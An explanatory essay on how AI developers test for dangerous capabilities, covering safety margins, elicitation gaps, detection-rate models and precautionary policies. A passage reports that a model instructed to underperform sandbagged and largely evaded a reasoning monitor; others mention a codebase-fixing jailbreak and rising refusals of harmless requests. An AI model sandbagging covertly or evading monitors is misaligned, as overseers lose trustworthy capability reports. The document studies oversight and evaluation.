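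The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could assign probabilities. These would show how quickly doubt adds up. If the conclusion requires five independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Independent arguments for the same claim reduce doubt. If there are three, any one of which would be enough, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000.

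People can be so sure that GPT-2 lacks a dangerous capability because it fails simple tasks, is many doublings away from the models that succeed, and can hardly read enough text to learn what it lacks. These reasons are not fully independent, but if one were mistaken, the others would remain. A model near the dangerous level passes most of the easier tests, is close to the models that succeed, and can learn from long documents, so the argument that it lacks the capability depends almost entirely on whether the testers used the right method.

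In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, whether or not they said so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one as an illustration, without claiming it would be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. By 2025, developers would no longer make the argument for some models. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI still used a form of the argument that year for gpt-oss, comparing it with a model it had already judged to be below its threshold.

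The developers of the strongest models of 2026 can no longer make the argument in this form about cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have completed long attacks on simulated networks without human help, and a single success at a task refutes the claim that a model can't do it. A developer that would have accepted failure on these simulations as evidence of safety can't easily dismiss success on them by pointing out that real networks have defenders. Developers can still make the argument for much weaker models, and for dangerous tasks on which a strong model fails even the early steps.

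Once a model has the ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent people from using that ability. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. It would be difficult to make for Kimi K3, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July assessment and anyone can download its weights.

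## Safety requirements built on measured capability

A developer that relies on safeguards needs a rule for when they are required. Usually, testers measure what the model can do and call for more safeguards if it has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

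The thresholds describe abilities, such as giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. To connect these to test results, OpenAI gives many of its tests an "indicative threshold", a score that it takes as a sign of the ability. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, that score is 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates who took it.

These rules require a developer to act only if a model reaches a capability threshold in testing, so they treat a model's failure to reach it as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers make this assumption without stating it. For future models, developers also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Nobody can predict how much more training separates a warning sign from the dangerous ability. Forecasters may also see too few generations of models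 before a dangerous one to build up a track record.

### What a margin has to cover

A safety margin is supposed to absorb these errors. What a developer's models will be able to do by the next test is

capability at the next test = measured capability × elicitation factor × growth factor

The margin, which is the threshold divided by the measured capability, has to be at least the elicitation factor times the growth factor. The elicitation factor is how much more capability the best available method would have drawn out of the model. The growth factor is how much capability rises before the next test.

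A hypothetical developer must add safeguards before its models reach a time horizon of 8 hours. Its testers measure 4 hours, so the margin is a factor of 2. Horizons double every four months, and the next test is in three months. Growth alone will multiply the horizon by 2^(3/4), or 1.68, which leaves a factor of 2/1.68 = 1.19 for any capability the testers missed. If the testers would have measured a horizon more than 19% longer with the best method, the developer's models will cross the threshold before the next test.

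| Elicitation gap | Time until the true horizon reaches 8 hours | Highest measured horizon that would have left enough margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 months | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 10% | 3.4 months | 4 hours 19 minutes |
| 19% | 3.0 months | 4 hours |
| 50% | 1.7 months | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 100% | already there | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 600% | already there | 41 minutes |

The last row matches the sevenfold rise that AISI found when it gave frontier models a larger token budget. Testing more often leaves less time for capability to grow between tests, but it does not close a gap of that size. If the hypothetical developer tested again after six weeks instead of three months, it could tolerate a gap of up to 54%.

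The margin also has to cover statistical error. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was five and a half times the estimate. A twofold margin would not cover that range even if elicitation were perfect and progress stopped.

The growth in this example comes from new models. A released model with fixed weights improves only when people find better ways to use it, so it probably improves more slowly. A developer checking whether last month's release is still safe can therefore use a smaller growth factor than one training a successor.

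### How weak tests delay the warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests miss things. They put danger on a single scale and assume that each test looks for a particular level of it. A model with true level y always fails tests above y. Tests at or below y detect the danger at some rate r, which they call the test sensitivity. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detected. The probability that this estimate is no higher than some level x is

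P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between x and the true level. The estimate can be as low as x only if all those tests missed.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/k below the truth. Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5 and models that gain one unit per period. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. With the more sensitive tests, the estimate averages half a unit too low, and the warning comes half a period late. With the less sensitive tests, the estimate averages two units too low, the warning comes about 1.5 periods late, and there is a chance of just under 10% that it never comes.

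Bova and colleagues then suppose that nobody has had time to build good tests for the most dangerous abilities, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the threshold crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to 40% for the weaker tests. For the stronger tests, it rises only from almost zero to about 10%, because they usually detect the danger between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

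The same formula gives the margin a tester needs. With constant sensitivity, the chance that the true level is more than m units above the estimate is at most e^(−km). To keep this chance to 5%, m has to be about 3/k, which is 1.5 units for the stronger tests but 6 units, more than half the scale, for the weaker ones. Worse testers therefore need a larger margin, but they can't tell from their results how bad they are. Positive controls are one way to measure this.

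Past accuracy can also mislead. In a simulation where competition makes developers spend less and less on new tests, the estimate follows the true level well for a while. The error then grows quickly once the models' capability exceeds what the tests built with early funding can measure. A margin based on earlier errors would then be too small. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between the current level of capability and the danger threshold, because testing only one leaves either a growing error or no visible trend.

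The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues don't expect their model's strong assumptions to hold in practice. They examined published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either. Their model also assumes there are no false alarms, but these occur when an AI cheats or has seen the answers.

### How policies set the margin

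In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for improvements in method) and wanted a sixfold buffer between its warning level and the dangerous one. If growth used up a factor of four, a factor of 1.5 remained for anything the testers had missed. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to increasing effective compute more than fivefold, so missing a single one could have exceeded the remaining margin. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning, but this would have helped only with techniques the testers knew about.

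Google DeepMind's 2024 framework relied on early-warning tests designed to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. The company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute. It promised an adequate buffer but did not specify its size.

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong). The post agrees that tests give lower bounds but objects that the whole point is to get an upper bound. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, also warns that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal more capability than the tests did. Yet when OpenAI compares biology scores with its thresholds, it adjusts only for questions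 the model refused to answer, not for what a better method might reveal.

OpenAI's requirements also depend partly on its competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A margin chosen this way could shrink without new evidence about what OpenAI's own model can do.

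METR has written template policies that companies can copy. Its *Safety and Security Framework* includes margins "to account for uncertainty in measurements", and their size depends on that uncertainty. Its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* builds the margin into the threshold. A company counts as below the threshold only if its model scores lower on every listed benchmark than figures "conservatively below the state-of-the-art". This suits companies well behind the leaders, because people have already used stronger models and seen what they can do. The company with the strongest model has no such experience to rely on.

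The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the most specific about what a safety margin is for. Developers that sign it have to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full capability, for capability gained after the assessment and for safeguards that fail. The Code asks for an appropriate margin but lets the developer decide its size. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the obligations that the AI Act, the law behind the Code, sets for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

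Of these rules, only Anthropic's early policy specified the size of the margin, and there is hardly any evidence to justify a particular size. In past cases, better elicitation has raised scores by anywhere from almost nothing to most of the scale, depending on what the original test left out. A developer could still defend a particular margin by showing how much capability its elicitation methods recover from models with known abilities, and how fast its own models have been improving.

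### From "shown to be dangerous" to "cannot rule it out"

Developers can also handle uncertainty about a model's capabilities by shifting the burden of proof. The simplest rule requires safeguards once tests show a dangerous capability, whereas a precautionary rule requires them unless the developer can show that the capability is absent. Under the precautionary rule, safeguards are therefore required even when the evidence is inconclusive.

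In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological or similar weapons. It did not apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, which it judged to be below its thresholds of concern. So a precautionary rule still needs some test result that counts as low enough not to require the stricter safeguards.

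OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, and it has kept the approach for later models. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI reports that the models exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four laboratory-knowledge tests, and concludes that it should treat them as High. Two of those three tests may now be too easy to show differences between strong models. OpenAI adds that studies of people doing real laboratory work might eventually change the conclusion. The written tests are therefore enough to require the safeguards, although they don't show that novices would succeed with the models' help.

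OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity capability as High but ruled out Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on protected targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI ran Sol against widely used, hardened software for days at a time. Sol found promising memory errors and in some cases gained partial control over them, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI counted that failure as evidence against Critical.

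Four weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model, Astra, which was still in development. It based this decision on preliminary results from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

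On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the finding to "meets". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

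OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert-led tests, in which experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a hardened browser's protections, on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

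These successes are lower bounds, which are the right kind of evidence that a model has reached a threshold. But success against a browser and an operating system does not by itself establish success against "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If OpenAI overstated Astra's capability by calling it Critical, the result was more protection than the model required.

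The precautionary decision put the stricter controls in place 25 days before OpenAI was sure that Astra needed them. Under a rule that required proof first, the company could have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under the old controls.

### The same model in biology

OpenAI rated Astra as High in biology but not Critical, and the second half of that judgement needs a ceiling. In biology, Critical means that a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four proxy tasks, and Astra fell short on all of them:

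| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a harmless virus's shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will mutate (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI concludes from these results that it does not need to treat Astra as Critical. In the same document, it calls evaluations a lower bound on potential capabilities. The two statements are compatible only if the thresholds are far enough below real danger to cover what the tests missed, and OpenAI doesn't claim to know that they are. It calls the thresholds preliminary and says that three of the four were difficult to set. It based those three on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.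 For the bacterial virus test, it also used a simple statistical prediction as a baseline.

OpenAI did adjust for refusals, a known source of underestimation because its models refuse many biology questions. For three of the Critical tests, it also ran a version trained to be helpful without refusing. On the tests for High, it counted each refusal as a correct answer and called the result a "conservative upper bound on performance". This raised Astra's score on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. The adjustment sets an upper bound on how much refusals could have lowered the score in that run. It doesn't cover questions that the model answered incorrectly but might have answered correctly with another prompt.

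OpenAI's tests also show that the conclusion depends on the model's cooperation. When the testers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. OpenAI writes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it sandbagged in biology, but they do mean that OpenAI can't use the lack of warnings from the monitor as evidence that it didn't.

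Scores far below a threshold are more reassuring than near misses. Astra would need a large improvement on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it was 0.072 short and almost exactly matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which suggests that general progress isn't helping much on that task. But none of the four tasks is itself dangerous, so this reasoning assumes that developing a new threat takes similar skills.

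### Whether the reports support their conclusions

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic generally failed to explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI placed it just below the High capability threshold without explaining why or saying what result would have changed that judgement. This matters beyond o3 because OpenAI later used o3 as the baseline when it judged gpt-oss safe to release.

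DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replies that a model isn't safe just because it is weaker than one that may be dangerous.

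Stein-Perlman's other complaint is about elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when the company tested it, though METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in the company's own test, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, since outsiders can't see enough to analyse the problem systematically, so they show that large errors happen but not how often.

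OpenAI's 2026 reports address part of this criticism. For each biology test, they give an indicative threshold and its basis, usually expert performance, and they report scores with and without refusals. This lets readers see which result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. The reports still don't show why a score of 0.600 on the viral-shell task should mark the point where a model becomes dangerous, or how much better a determined outsider might do.

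OpenAI also explains why it is retiring two of the three tests it used in July to rule out Critical for GPT-5.6. In one, the name of a setting in the test environment revealed how many answers were correct. That flaw could only have helped the models, so their failure is still some evidence that they lack the capability. In the other, scores came from an AI model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements, so a design that would have worked could have received a low score.

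### Acting on demonstrations, or assuming the worst

Some of these difficulties disappear if policy responds only to what models have demonstrably done. One reproducible success is enough to trigger a requirement, and nobody has to prove an upper limit on the model's capability. Governments can act quickly on such a demonstration. Riegler and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both for all its customers in order to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted essentially of asking a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government lifted the restriction about three weeks later, after government researchers had tested the safeguards.

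The episode also showed that a successful jailbreak doesn't establish how much it adds to what people can already do. Anthropic replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and nobody had an agreed way to measure the difference the jailbreak made. A poor grader can also count failed attempts as successes. Riegler and colleagues made 225 automated attempts to get harmful output from Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge counted 40% as successes, often because it mistook a structured refusal for compliance. One of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them.

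Demonstrations also help little in deciding whether to release a model, because that decision usually comes before outsiders have had much time to try it. If no demonstration exists yet, people will take that as a sign of safety, even when the developer warns them not to. A policy based only on demonstrations therefore works best for harms that start small and leave time to respond. It is much less suitable for a model whose weights the developer is about to publish.

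Developers could instead assume that every model has dangerous capabilities, but the safeguards would make harmless models less useful. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks that have no obvious connection to security. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. In biology, the extra safety training reduced unsafe answers to the most severe requests from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, but refusals of harmless requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. The added refusals seem justified for a model that might help make a weapon, but they would bring no benefit for a model that can't. Treating all models alike would also remove a developer's reason to find out which ones are dangerous.

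Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. If a developer can't justify an assumption, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests. For high-risk systems, they would stop development unless the assumptions very probably hold. Since they believe that nobody can currently justify the assumption of full elicitation for autonomous systems, this could halt work on the strongest models. Whether that would be reasonable depends mostly on how likely one thinks it is that tests have missed a catastrophic ability in such a model.

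Developers could adopt the milder half of the proposal immediately by publishing each result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions: the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals and any training on the task. For each negative finding, they could also report how far the result fell below the threshold and why they think that margin is large enough. Outsiders could then redo the calculation, assuming a larger gap between measured and actual capability or faster capability growth, and check whether the conclusion still held.

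A published lower bound would still go out of date when someone built a better scaffold. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion weights, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-made components, the same model found none that a crash could confirm. They argue that whoever builds such a system should have to assess what it can do, because the builder controls it and can foresee its effects. They write that current regulation does not clearly cover the builder.
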